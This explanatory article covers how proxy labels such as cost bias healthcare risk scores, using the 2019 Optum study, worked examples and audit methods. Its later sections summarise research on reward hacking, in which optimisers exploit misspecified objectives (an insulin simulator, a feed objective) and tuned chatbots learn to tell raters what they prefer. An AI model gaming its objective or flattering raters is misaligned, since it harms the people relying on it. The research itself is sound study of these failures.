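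Agreement between measures means little if they share a flaw, as with the crime-risk scores built on arrests. Here the flaws differ to some extent. A doctor has to decide to record a diagnosis, but a blood pressure cuff gives a reading whether or not anyone suspects illness. If patients with equal scores were really equally sick, all six measures would be unlikely to err in the same direction. None of them can show the health of people who get no care at all.

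### What the doctors changed

Doctors were free to recommend patients from the 55th percentile up, so the score did not decide everything. Optum cited the doctors' role in its defence. In a 2019 news report stored in the AI Incident Database, the company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, "including, most importantly, the doctor's expertise".

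The study tested how much difference this made. Patients entered the programme in 1.3 percent of the patient-years in the sample. The researchers compared these patients with the ones that four other rules would have picked for the same number of places:

| How the places are filled | Black patients among those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 19.2% | 3.3% |
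| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted illness | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The Black share of enrolled patients was less than one percentage point away from what a random draw among patients with similar scores would have produced. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic illness than randomly drawn ones. The hospital could have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent by using a decent forecast of illness to choose the same number of people from each score band.

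This doesn't prove that the doctors had poor judgement. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether insurance cover was continuous. Doctors may also have considered things that a count of conditions leaves out, such as whether a patient would answer the phone. But Optum's argument holds only if doctors find the sick patients whom the score ranks too low, and at this hospital they mostly did not.

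### If the programme exists to save money

The strongest defence of the cost label is that hospitals run these programmes partly to reduce spending. The hospital in the study had contracts that made it bear some of the financial risk of its patients' care, so it could lose money on expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the maker's choice was reasonable. Cost is also convenient. Obermeyer told Scientific American that it is "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's needs and requires no cleaning of the data. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so a maker that switched to predicting illness might have looked worse than its competitors.

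But total cost is a doubtful target even for saving money. A nurse's phone calls cannot make a planned hip replacement cheaper. Care management mainly works by preventing crises that put patients in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A programme meant to save money should therefore predict avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits and unplanned admissions, which the study suggests as an alternative label.

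Hospitals can also overestimate how much a programme saves. If it enrols people after an unusually expensive year, many of them would have cost less the next year anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* warns that this may explain apparent savings, and that patients who used a lot of care in the past will not necessarily do so in future. A hospital that compares its patients' bills before and after enrolment may therefore believe that its selection works even if the programme has changed nothing.

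The argument also depends on the stated goal, which for this score was to find patients with complex health needs. If the hospital's stated goal had been to spend less next year, a cost score would have been close to its ideal target, and critics would have had to argue with the goal itself.

### One hospital, and then 3.7 million patients

The result came from a single academic hospital, which may have unusual patients, doctors or billing habits. The best evidence that it holds elsewhere comes from the algorithm's maker, which had the most to lose from it. After the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the finding. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is a total, not an average per patient, so it doesn't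 show whether the national gap was as large as the hospital's. The national data also leave out people on Medicare and people without insurance.

The study's data are confidential, but the researchers released a synthetic version that imitates the statistical patterns of the real records. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used it in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* to show that a model's inputs matter as well as its label. When they removed past spending and demographic details from the inputs of a model trained on cost, the model identified more high-need patients and more Black patients. This result helps explain how the bias works, but it cannot show how widespread the problem is because the synthetic data imitate records from the same hospital.

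Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells competing scores, found no indication of racial bias when it tested two of its own models on a 5 percent sample of people in traditional Medicare. Both models rely on diagnoses and are intended for Medicare patients, so they differ from Impact Pro in more than one way. Milliman was checking its own product, as Optum was when it confirmed the opposite result. If both are right, the size of the gap depends on the model and the population, so a buyer can't assume that the 2019 figures apply to another score and would have to draw the graph for that score.

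### Cost-based scores after 2019

UnitedHealth did not dispute the numbers. It told the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That statement fairly describes the calibration check for cost but doesn't address the check for health. The company added that the product also identifies gaps in patients' care, which doctors can address. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the chief executive, asking UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Eight large insurers declined Scientific American's request to comment on the study.

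The maker also began working with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost. In a first test, this label reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 percent. It is less clear what customers received. Optum kept selling the product, and on a marketing page from about 2024, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, it promises to find the people "who will benefit most" from such programmes by "predicting future risk". A hospital would still have to ask what "risk" refers to.

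Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied "remain in use today". He said that developers often sell predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs", which makes it hard to tell how common cost-based scores are. He also argued that the problem goes beyond race, because poorer, rural and less educated patients also get less care than they need. Obermeyer has an interest in the subject because he co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms, though it does so for free.

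Washington State's Health Home programme coordinates care for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. To qualify, a person must have one chronic condition and be at risk of a second. Washington State Health Care Authority's *Transition and Phase-Out Plan* (2025) defines being at risk as a score of 1.5 or more on a tool called PRISM. According to a footnote, a score of 1.5 means that a person's medical costs are expected to be 50 percent above the average for disabled people on Medicaid. The state therefore uses predicted spending as a proxy for the risk of another illness. A man with asthma and early signs of heart disease who avoids doctors could be at high risk of a second condition and still score below 1.5.

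The plan said that eligibility would not change when a federal trial linked to the programme ended in December 2025. *Medicaid Health Home State Profile* (2026), updated in March 2026, lists the programme as still running, with a predictive risk score as part of the entry rule. The Washington State Health Care Authority's provider page, *Health Home*, gives the same threshold and links to an explanation of the "medical expenditure risk score". This does not show that PRISM disadvantages any group, but the state could check using the claims and scores it has. Everyone in the programme has Medicaid, so differences in access may be smaller than among the hospital's patients, or may be between urban and rural patients rather than between races.

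The *RSST Transparency Executive Summary* from California's Medicaid agency, DHCS, describes a broader aim for its statewide tool, which should help care teams find needs such as missed preventive visits, unmanaged behavioural health conditions and unstable housing. A missed visit costs an insurer nothing, so a model trained only on spending could easily score a patient who misses visits as needing less help.

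## Why a proxy that looks accurate fails when people are selected by it

Sicker people cost more to treat on average, so spending tracks illness fairly well across a whole population. But a care programme enrols only the people at the top of the ranking, where a proxy can be much less accurate than it is overall.

### Need plus an error

Each patient's proxy can be written as a sum:

P = N + b + u

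N is the patient's need. The term b is an error that everyone in a group shares, such as the lower bills of people who live far from a hospital. The term u is random error, which averages to zero in every group. For example, one patient's fall leads to an ambulance ride and a large bill, while another with the same injury gets a lift from a neighbour.

Random error puts some people in the wrong order. Suppose need follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. If the random error u is also normal, with variance v, and b is zero, people with a score of p have an average need of p / (1 + v). With v = 0.25, people who score 2 have an average need of 1.6. Some places go to the wrong people, but no group loses more than another.

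An error b shared by everyone in a group moves the whole group up or down the ranking. If b is 0 for town patients and −0.5 for country patients, every country patient ranks level with a town patient whose need is 0.5 lower. Collecting more records doesn't help, because a shared error doesn't average out.

### A correlation of 0.97 and 29 percent of the places

In a hypothetical example, 50,000 town patients and 50,000 country patients have the same distribution of need. There is no random error, and country patients' recorded cost is 0.5 lower at every level of need.

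Half the patients have an error of 0 and half have an error of −0.5, so the variance of the error is 0.25² = 0.0625. The error is unrelated to need, so the variance of the proxy is 1 + 0.0625 = 1.0625. The correlation between proxy and need is then 1 / √1.0625, or about 0.97, which most developers would consider very good.

Now suppose the programme has places for 10 percent of patients. Let Q(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above x. A town patient gets a place if their need is above some threshold c, but a country patient's need has to be above c + 0.5. The threshold that fills the places solves:

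½ Q(c) + ½ Q(c + 0.5) = 0.10

The cutoff is c ≈ 1.07. Of town patients, 14.2 percent are above it, but only 5.8 percent of country patients are above 1.57. Country patients therefore get 5.8 / (14.2 + 5.8) = 29 percent of the places, or about 2,900 out of 10,000. They would have got 5,000 if the health system had ranked people by need.

With places for only 3 percent, c rises to about 1.69. The programme then takes 4.57 percent of town patients and 1.43 percent of country patients, whose share of the places falls to 24 percent. The same calculation for other cut-offs gives this table:

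| Share of all patients chosen | Country patients' share of places | Average need of those chosen | Average need if chosen by need itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 29% | 1.70 | 1.75 |
| 3% | 24% | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| 1% | 20% | 2.60 | 2.67 |

Country patients lose more as the programme gets more selective because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. Requiring an extra 0.5 of need excludes a third of the people who would otherwise qualify when the programme admits half of all patients, but about three-quarters when it admits only 1 percent.

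The last two columns are almost the same, so an auditor who checked only how sick the enrolled patients were would find very little wrong. Random error with a variance of 0.0625 would also give a correlation of 0.97 and an average need of 1.70 in the top 10 percent, but it would split the places evenly between the groups. An auditor can detect a group error by comparing the groups' health at equal scores, but not from the correlation or the average need.

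In real data, bills don't follow a bell curve, the gap may widen with illness, and groups often differ in need, as they did in the 2019 study of the cost-based score.

If the health system knew that the gap was exactly 0.5, it could add 0.5 to every country patient's score and choose the right people. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. A planner who wants fair outcomes should still train on a biased label, provided it carries some information about the real outcome, and then correct for the bias when setting thresholds. But the planner needs separate evidence about need to know how large the bias is, and must be free to treat the groups differently. Rambachan and colleagues note that regulators prohibit firms from explicitly using group membership in hiring. Their advice to keep every input also depends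 on making the correction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, leaving out some inputs can improve a ranking that hasn't been corrected.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In the example, the proxy was equally good for everyone in a group and nobody changed their behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts a wider range of failures into four forms.

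The regressional form needs only random error, because selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors that happen to be high. Suppose a clinic calls back the patients with the highest blood pressure on a single reading. Its patients' true pressure averages 130 with a standard deviation of 15, and the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of 10. Patients who read 170 then have a true pressure of about 158 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can use Bayes' rule to pull extreme readings back towards the average.

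If every patient has had one reading, the correction improves the estimates but doesn't change the ranking. It changes the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a finding that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3 percent, four times what their share of schools would predict, and that very low rates also cluster in small samples. Small hospitals are likely to appear at both ends of a league table for the same reason.

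In the extremal form, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among people with diabetes, lower blood sugar usually means better control of the disease, but software that kept pushing it lower would eventually make patients faint. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the developers fitted too simple a formula to the ordinary range from cases where the underlying process changes at the extremes.

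The causal form occurs when the people in charge act on the proxy, or on something that connects it to the goal. Fever often accompanies infection, so a falling temperature is normally a good sign. If a ward gives every patient paracetamol, temperatures fall but the infections continue, and a warning score that uses temperature becomes less reliable. This can happen even when the staff understand how fever works and aren't trying to fool anyone.

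The adversarial form involves someone with different aims. A private Medicare plan has a financial reason to record more diagnoses, which can raise a risk score that counts them even if members' health stays the same. When the regulator's own incentive causes this, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

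### Proxies that were wrong from the start

The four forms can occur together, and the cost label doesn't fit neatly under any of them. The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant is an ignored additional cause, where the metric depends on both the goal and something else, here access to care. They treat this as a worse version of the regressional form, which is reasonable if access varies at random. If access varies by group, the result is the shift in the worked example.

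An auditor can often use dates to tell whether a proxy was wrong from the start or people learned to game it later. The cost label was already wrong in records from before any hospital used the score. Gaming appears after a proxy is in use. For example, recorded diagnoses may jump in the year a payment rule changes, with no matching change in blood test results or deaths.

The remedies are different too. Manheim suggests keeping some metrics secret, choosing them at random, using several at once, or deciding afterwards which ones count. Secrecy and random choice make a metric harder to game, but also somewhat less fair and open. They would not have helped the patients whom the cost label ranked too low, because nobody was gaming that label. Those patients needed a different label or a correction.

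A proxy can also get worse over time without anyone gaming it. Braganza describes research on science in which no researcher responds to incentives. Careless methods produce more papers, and laboratories that publish more train more of the next generation, so those methods spread. Something similar could happen among clinics if those with short appointments grow fastest and others copy them, and an investigator would find no cheating.

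### Objectives that leave out things people value

So far the proxy has been a poor measure of one outcome, but a tool can also measure two outcomes perfectly and ignore two others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when software keeps optimising such an incomplete objective.

Their model has L outcomes that people care about, of which the objective includes only J. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one outcome means less of another. In their example, a content feed has four outcomes, the total benefit is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The same arithmetic works for the invented discharge tool. Suppose it counts beds freed and patients who stay out of hospital, but not families' free time or patients' trust. The two measured outcomes start at 1 each and the two unmeasured ones at 7 each:

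| Stage | Each measured outcome | Each unmeasured outcome | Total the tool sees | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the tool helps, because the hospital had been neglecting its beds. It then keeps taking staff time from families to free a few more beds. The total it reports rises throughout, but the hospital ends up worse off than before it bought the tool.

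Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every outcome omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem gives conditions under which total benefit eventually falls below any given level, whichever outcomes the objective includes. At least one omitted outcome must be able to fall very far. Trade-offs must also get steadily worse, because each extra unit of a measured outcome either brings less benefit or requires giving up more of something else. Finally, the objective must stay fixed while the optimiser increases it as far as possible.

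Hospitals meet some of these conditions. Staff time is limited, and the hundredth bed freed in a month probably helps less than the first. But a tool that catches sepsis early may both save lives and free beds, and managers usually step in long before an optimiser reaches its limit. The theorem describes the outcome of unlimited optimisation, which may be far from what happens in a particular hospital. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) points out that the theorem covers only settings with worsening trade-offs, and argues that proxies can be exploited in other settings too.

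A more recent model can be used to predict which outcomes will suffer. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. Let w be how much people value a quality, r how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The system gives an evaluated quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, but gives one the evaluation omits only (1 − λ)w.

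Suppose doctors value billing detail and clarity equally in an AI scribe's notes (w = 1 for both), but the vendor's tests reward billing detail at r = 2 and ignore clarity. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1.5 for billing detail and 0.5 for clarity. A buyer could make this comparison before signing a contract. Wang and Huang conclude that such distortion is built into any limited evaluation and is "not a correctable bug". This conclusion is too strong for many medical tools, because the proof assumes that one quality can improve only if another gets less effort, whereas a better microphone could improve both.

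### How hard the tool selects

A proxy is safest when selection is weak, and several results from the past few years put this more exactly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that has a correlation of r with the true goal under current practice. They prove that, for a new way of making decisions:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are in standard deviations. D measures how far the new decisions move from current practice, and is zero if nothing changes. For a programme that used to choose patients at random and now takes the top share s, D equals 1/s − 1, which is 9 for the top 10 percent and 99 for the top 1 percent.

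In the worked example, the formula guarantees an average need of at least 1.06 among the top 10 percent, 0.92 among the top 3 percent and 0.26 among the top 1 percent. It guarantees nothing for the top 0.5 percent. The real averages are much higher, because the formula allows for the worst kind of error that a correlation of 0.97 permits. The formula covers only the average, so it would not have revealed the problem with the country patients.

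Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, in which software chose insulin doses. The true goal was patients' health, but the proxy prioritised spending less on insulin. The starting policy had a health score of −72.6 (in thousands, where higher is better). Software that optimised the proxy without a penalty scored −599.0. Adding a penalty for blood sugar levels and doses that were rare under the starting policy raised the score to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of software trained on the true goal.

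Penalising unusual doses alone brought no improvement. Repeated slightly smaller doses leave a patient with dangerous blood sugar, even though each one looks harmless. A hospital that wants to keep a tool close to current practice should therefore track patient outcomes as well as how often staff change a decision.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an earlier study with a related simulator, treated cost as part of the goal, so it counted software that pursued health alone as a failure. Whether that is a failure depends on the stated goal. Five of the nine proxies tested across four simulated settings led to worse results on the true goal, sometimes suddenly as the software became more capable.

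Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call their version Goldilocks' law. A little optimisation of a poor proxy can be better than none, but unlimited optimisation by a very capable system ends in disaster. Their main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. They acknowledge this assumption as a limitation, and it hardly holds in medicine. A score that ranks patients for phone calls also has far less freedom than the systems they have in mind.

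For proxies learned from people's judgements, such as the ratings used to tune chatbots, the safe amount of optimisation also depends on how much data there is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is how far the tuned system may move from the original. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by about 41 percent at most. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but these used a large language model in place of human judges. The formula also treats errors in the judgements as random. If patients consistently prefer reassuring answers, collecting more ratings will not correct that bias, and the chatbot will learn to reassure them.

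### What kind of error it is, and how often someone corrects it

The size of the largest errors matters as well as the average error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when need and error are both normally distributed and need varies more than error, stricter selection keeps raising average need, even though the correlation between the proxy and need among those selected falls towards zero. They call this case benign. The worked example shows that selection can be benign on average while one group loses most of its places.

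If very large errors are fairly common, the outcome can be much worse. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, high errors coincide with low values of the goal, and the average value of the goal among the people selected falls towards zero as selection tightens. They built the case to show what is possible, so we can't infer from it how often this happens. But a few medical bills are enormous, and someone who needs one very expensive operation may need little help from a nurse afterwards. Capping extreme bills before training is a simple precaution.

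Error is also less harmful when it is unrelated to the decision. A random coding mistake affects patients whether or not they get a place in the programme. But if patients in the programme get more tests, the programme itself makes them look sicker in the next year's data.

Frequent corrections can make up for much of a proxy's error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people regularly update the objective to include whatever matters most at the time, total benefit keeps rising, provided the system moves slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources. In the discharge example, the hospital would add families' free time to the objective once that time had fallen to the same level as beds. Another solution is to stop the tool from changing anything the objective leaves out, but the hospital would first have to know what those things are.

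*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that automates part of this work. The method trains software on a flawed proxy, has judges compare the results with those of a trusted older policy, and adjusts the proxy mainly where it rated bad results too highly. In simulations, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning an objective from scratch. It depends on the judges recognising the worse result, and a reviewer who saw only the insulin bill would have approved the policy that harmed the patients.

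## Testing before deployment when true need is not recorded

To find an error that affects a whole group, an auditor has to compare the tool's scores with a measure of the ideal target. If a good measure had been easy to get, the developers would probably have trained the tool on it. The auditor can't use the label instead because, as *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out, a fairness check inherits any bias in the outcome it uses.

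Checking a score takes much less data than training it. To train its score, Ruth's health system needed labels for 100,000 patients, all in the same format. To check the finished score, it could pay a nurse to visit 200 of them. It could also use information that becomes available only after scoring, such as deaths over the following year. A measure too rough for decisions about one patient can still show a difference between the averages of two groups, provided it is about equally rough for both.

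### A measure of need from outside the model

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for clinical tools that are not yet in use. The name stands for reliability (whether scores change when a hospital codes the same facts differently), inclusivity (whether the tool works equally well for different groups), sensitivity (how many patients change category when the threshold moves), equity and deployability. Four of the five are scored as pass, fail or inconclusive. A score that predicts cost instead of need could pass all four, because none of them checks whether cost was the right thing to predict.

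The equity test does ask. The auditor calculates a rank correlation between the scores and a measure of need, which is 1 if both put the patients in the same order, and looks for at least 0.70. The auditor also subtracts each group's average need from its average score and looks for gaps larger than 0.10. The measure of need has to meet three conditions:

- It doesn't depend on the label, or on the data from which the developers built the label.
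- A clinician can defend it as a sign of need, not of care received.
- It comes from outside the data that feed the model.

Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest using nurses' ratings of how ill patients are, triage levels, or an outside source's records of deaths after discharge as measures of need. The 2019 study's count of chronic conditions might not qualify, since diagnoses were also among the score's inputs.

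The choice of measure can reverse the result. For a model of 10,000 artificial patients, the correlation was 0.73 with the recorded outcome and 0.60 with an index of other illnesses, so one figure was above the mark and the other below it. For a readmission model built on about 99,000 real hospital stays of people with diabetes, the correlation was 0.15 with the outcome and 0.76 with the number of earlier inpatient stays. But earlier stays were one of the model's inputs, so the 0.76 partly reflects their use. None of the need measures in the six real datasets was independent, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the equity result as a diagnostic, not a pass mark. If two measures disagree, the hospital should look for a better one before drawing a conclusion.

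A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a score is poor. In one dataset, 7.5 percent of people had heart disease, and with a yes-or-no outcome that rare, even a perfect ranking can't reach a correlation above about 0.46. A high correlation isn't reassuring either, since the score in the town-and-country example had one of 0.97. The group gap is more useful, but it subtracts quantities that may be on different scales. If the average score is 0.30 and the average need is 0.18 in every group, every group has a gap of 0.12 even though none is worse off than another. It is safer to compare the groups' gaps with each other, or to use the measure of need in the graph from the 2019 study.

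An independent measure can also be biased. Sax and colleagues found that nurses set triage levels too low more often for Black patients than for White patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* notes that the nurses' triage levels in a hospital dataset often used for research may contain errors that nobody has checked. Deaths are harder to miscount, but counting them misses people like Ruth, who was breathless for months and survived.

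### Whether the score predicts something else better

An auditor may have several imperfect measures of the goal, and also know of something the score should not be tracking. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this into a statistical test. The test requires the score to predict a permissible outcome better than an impermissible one. For a care-management score, it could work like this:

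1. Choose the outcomes. The permissible one might be "among the sickest 10 percent next year" and the impermissible one "among the most expensive 10 percent".
2. Set aside some of the patients and use them to convert the score into a probability of each outcome separately.
3. For each remaining patient, calculate the error for both outcomes. If the probability was 0.7 and the outcome occurred, the squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.
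4. Subtract the error for the permissible outcome from the error for the impermissible one, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero.

If they do, the score passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the score may be tracking the wrong thing or the sample may be too small. When there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks the errors within each patient and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the largest error.

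Coston's two applications are outside healthcare. In the first, a model predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. Gender was the hardest of four outcomes to predict for 45.7 percent of students and the easiest for 2.4 percent, so the model passed the test for gender. Race was the easiest to predict for 91 percent, so the model did not pass the test for race, and neither did a version trained to hide race.

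The result for race is weaker than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were White. If a score were pure noise, Step 2 would give every student a 93 percent probability of being White, an error of only 0.005 for each White student. For an outcome that half the students have, the error would be 0.25. Race would therefore look easier to predict than first-year grades for 93 percent of students. Coston calibrates each outcome separately to put them on a common scale, but this doesn't remove the problem.

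The same study has better evidence that the model tracks race. The model ranked a random White student above a random non-White student 89 percent of the time, but it ranked a random student with above-median first-year grades above one with below-median grades only 63 percent of the time. A hospital auditor can avoid the difficulty by choosing outcomes that are equally common, like the two groups of 10 percent in step 1.

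The second application was COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict reoffending. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. Coston adds that passing the test would not have made re-arrest a good measure of crime. Similarly, a medical score could pass because it predicts recorded diagnoses well, even if many sick people have no recorded diagnosis.

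A score can also pass the test and still harm a group. The score in the town-and-country example predicts need almost perfectly but only weakly predicts where a patient lives. It would easily pass a test with "lives in the country" as the impermissible outcome, even though country patients lose many of their places when it is used.

### Comparing labels before training

Developers often have several possible labels and could compare them before building anything. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offer a method for this called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a program that compresses each patient's record, then tries to rebuild it. The program's errors shrink as it trains on more records, until the improvement levels off. AEquity uses this curve to estimate how many records the program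 needs to learn a group well. It reports the estimate as a power of two, so a value of 7 means about 128 records, and each additional point doubles the number.

A higher value means a group is harder to learn, usually because its members vary more. For each candidate label, the researchers take the patients it marks as high-risk and calculate the value separately for Black and White patients. If the label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two values should be close.

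They tried this on 1,024 patients from the public data for the cost-based score (presumably the synthetic version). With total cost as the label, the values for Black and White high-risk patients differed by 0.47 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Since 2 to the power of 0.47 is about 1.39, the program needed about 39 percent more records for one group than for the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the confidence interval for the difference was −0.04 to 0.16, which includes zero. Avoidable cost, like total cost, gave a significant difference. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under all three labels, though least under chronic conditions.

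According to Gulamali and colleagues, models trained on the three labels predict them about equally well for Black and White patients, so accuracy doesn't help in choosing a label. But AEquity measures how varied patients are, not how ill they are. If the Black patients a label selects were all sicker than the White patients it selects but no more varied, AEquity could show no difference. It could also show a difference for a perfect label if one group had a wider mix of diseases. The researchers already knew which label was biased, which helps but also makes the example an easy one.

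Their second case shows the risk of relying on the number alone. In a national health survey, the Black–White difference was 1.00 for the label "death within one year" and 0.60 for "death within five years", so they preferred the five-year label. The one-year label may still be more useful to a hospital choosing whom to telephone next week.

### Changing details that should not matter

With a language model, an auditor can also present a case, change one detail that has no bearing on the decision, and check whether the answer changes. This test requires no measure of need, because the right answer, whatever it is, should be the same both times.

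*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) applied the test to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Zhang took 220 emergency visits from a public dataset and wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each of 32 variables, such as insurance, housing, neighbourhood crime and time of arrival. The model assigned an Emergency Severity Index level to each visit on its own and with each sentence added in turn. For three-quarters of the variables, the average level differed significantly between the favourable and unfavourable versions. For some variables, both sentences moved the level in the same direction, as if the model were responding to the topic regardless of what the sentence said about it.

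The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to have arrived by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level. The model could therefore rate White patients as more urgent without using race at all.

However, several of the details are relevant. A nurse might reasonably worry more about a patient who left hospital within the past two weeks, or who is afraid of a violent partner. Some pairs also change two details. The private-car patient "recogniz[ed] his symptoms promptly", while the ambulance patient had been delayed. The three-quarters figure therefore includes sensible caution as well as bias.

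Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) address much of this in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, which tests ten models on 352 children's emergency visits. They report race, language, insurance and housing separately from details that may matter clinically. They ran each model five times on the same cases and excluded one that gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4 percent of cases. To check that their most stable model wasn't simply ignoring added text, they added that the child was having a seizure, and the model raised the urgency in every case.

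The prompt told the models to disregard non-clinical details. Across all the added details, the share of answers that changed still ranged from 5 percent, for a small model the team had trained on triage cases, to 41 percent, for a larger medical model. Some of these changes are a reaction to any extra text. Before its triage training, the small model changed 19 percent of its answers when told that the patient spoke English and 26 percent when told that the patient needed an interpreter. The direction of the changes differed more, since the model rated 5 percent of cases as more urgent with "English" and 17 percent with "interpreter". An auditor should therefore compare the two altered versions of a case with each other as well as with the original.

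It can be hard to decide which details are irrelevant, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied on physicians' judgments. The researchers rewrote patients' descriptions in a more emotional or hesitant tone, or changed the patient's gender, and had different physicians judge the different versions. Among cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. The physicians' own accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because the researchers had selected cases on which physicians were stable.

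Testing whether the cost-based score changes when a patient's race is changed would not have revealed its problem, because race was not one of its inputs.

### Asking clinicians to read the charts

If no suitable measure of need exists, a hospital can create one for a small sample. Clinicians read patients' charts and answer a question taken from the written ideal target, such as "would this person have benefited from a weekly call?" They should not see the score, and ideally not the patient's race or address. Two or three people should read each chart so the auditor can see how often they disagree. Gourabathina and colleagues similarly used the majority answer of three physicians.

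The sample should include many patients whom the tool did not select, because a hospital that reviews only the patients it enrolled will learn nothing about the others. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) found a similar problem with AI-made labels for remote jobs. The faulty labels produced an estimate of 0.086, when the true value was 0.150. Removing the false positives lowered the estimate to 0.077, but restoring the remote jobs that the labels had missed raised it to 0.153. Checking only the jobs labelled as remote would therefore have missed the errors that had lowered the estimate.

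Suppose reviewers read the charts of 100 town patients and 100 country patients whose scores were just below the threshold, and judge that 20 of the town patients and 35 of the country patients needed a nurse. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 27. This result suggests a problem but does not measure it precisely. With 30 charts from each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from −7 to 37, and the hospital would learn very little. If three reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every chart, the larger review takes 150 hours.

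Software can help choose which records to review. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for medical images where a model's output differs from the recorded label, and for groups where this happens often. The method is less sensitive when the model has learned the systematic error in the labels. A small set of clean labels confirms a bias more directly.

Reviewers can only judge what someone wrote down. Ruth's chart contains nothing about the spring when she could hardly climb the stairs, so a careful reviewer could still conclude that she was fine. For patients who seldom come in, the hospital would also have to phone or visit them at home.

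### How wrong the label would have to be

Sometimes nobody can measure the error in a label, but it is still possible to work out how much a given error would matter. This is sensitivity analysis, which *The Fragility of Fairness* recommends when developers can't avoid a proxy. The auditor assumes errors of several sizes and recalculates the result for each. In the town-and-country example, with places for 10 percent of patients, the results are:

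| Assumed shortfall in country patients' recorded cost (standard deviations of need) | Country patients' share of places |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.50 | 29% |

Suppose the hospital won't accept a share below 40 percent. The share reaches that level at a shortfall of about 0.23, so the hospital only needs to know whether the real shortfall is larger or smaller than 0.23. A chart review can sometimes show this even when it can't give an exact figure.

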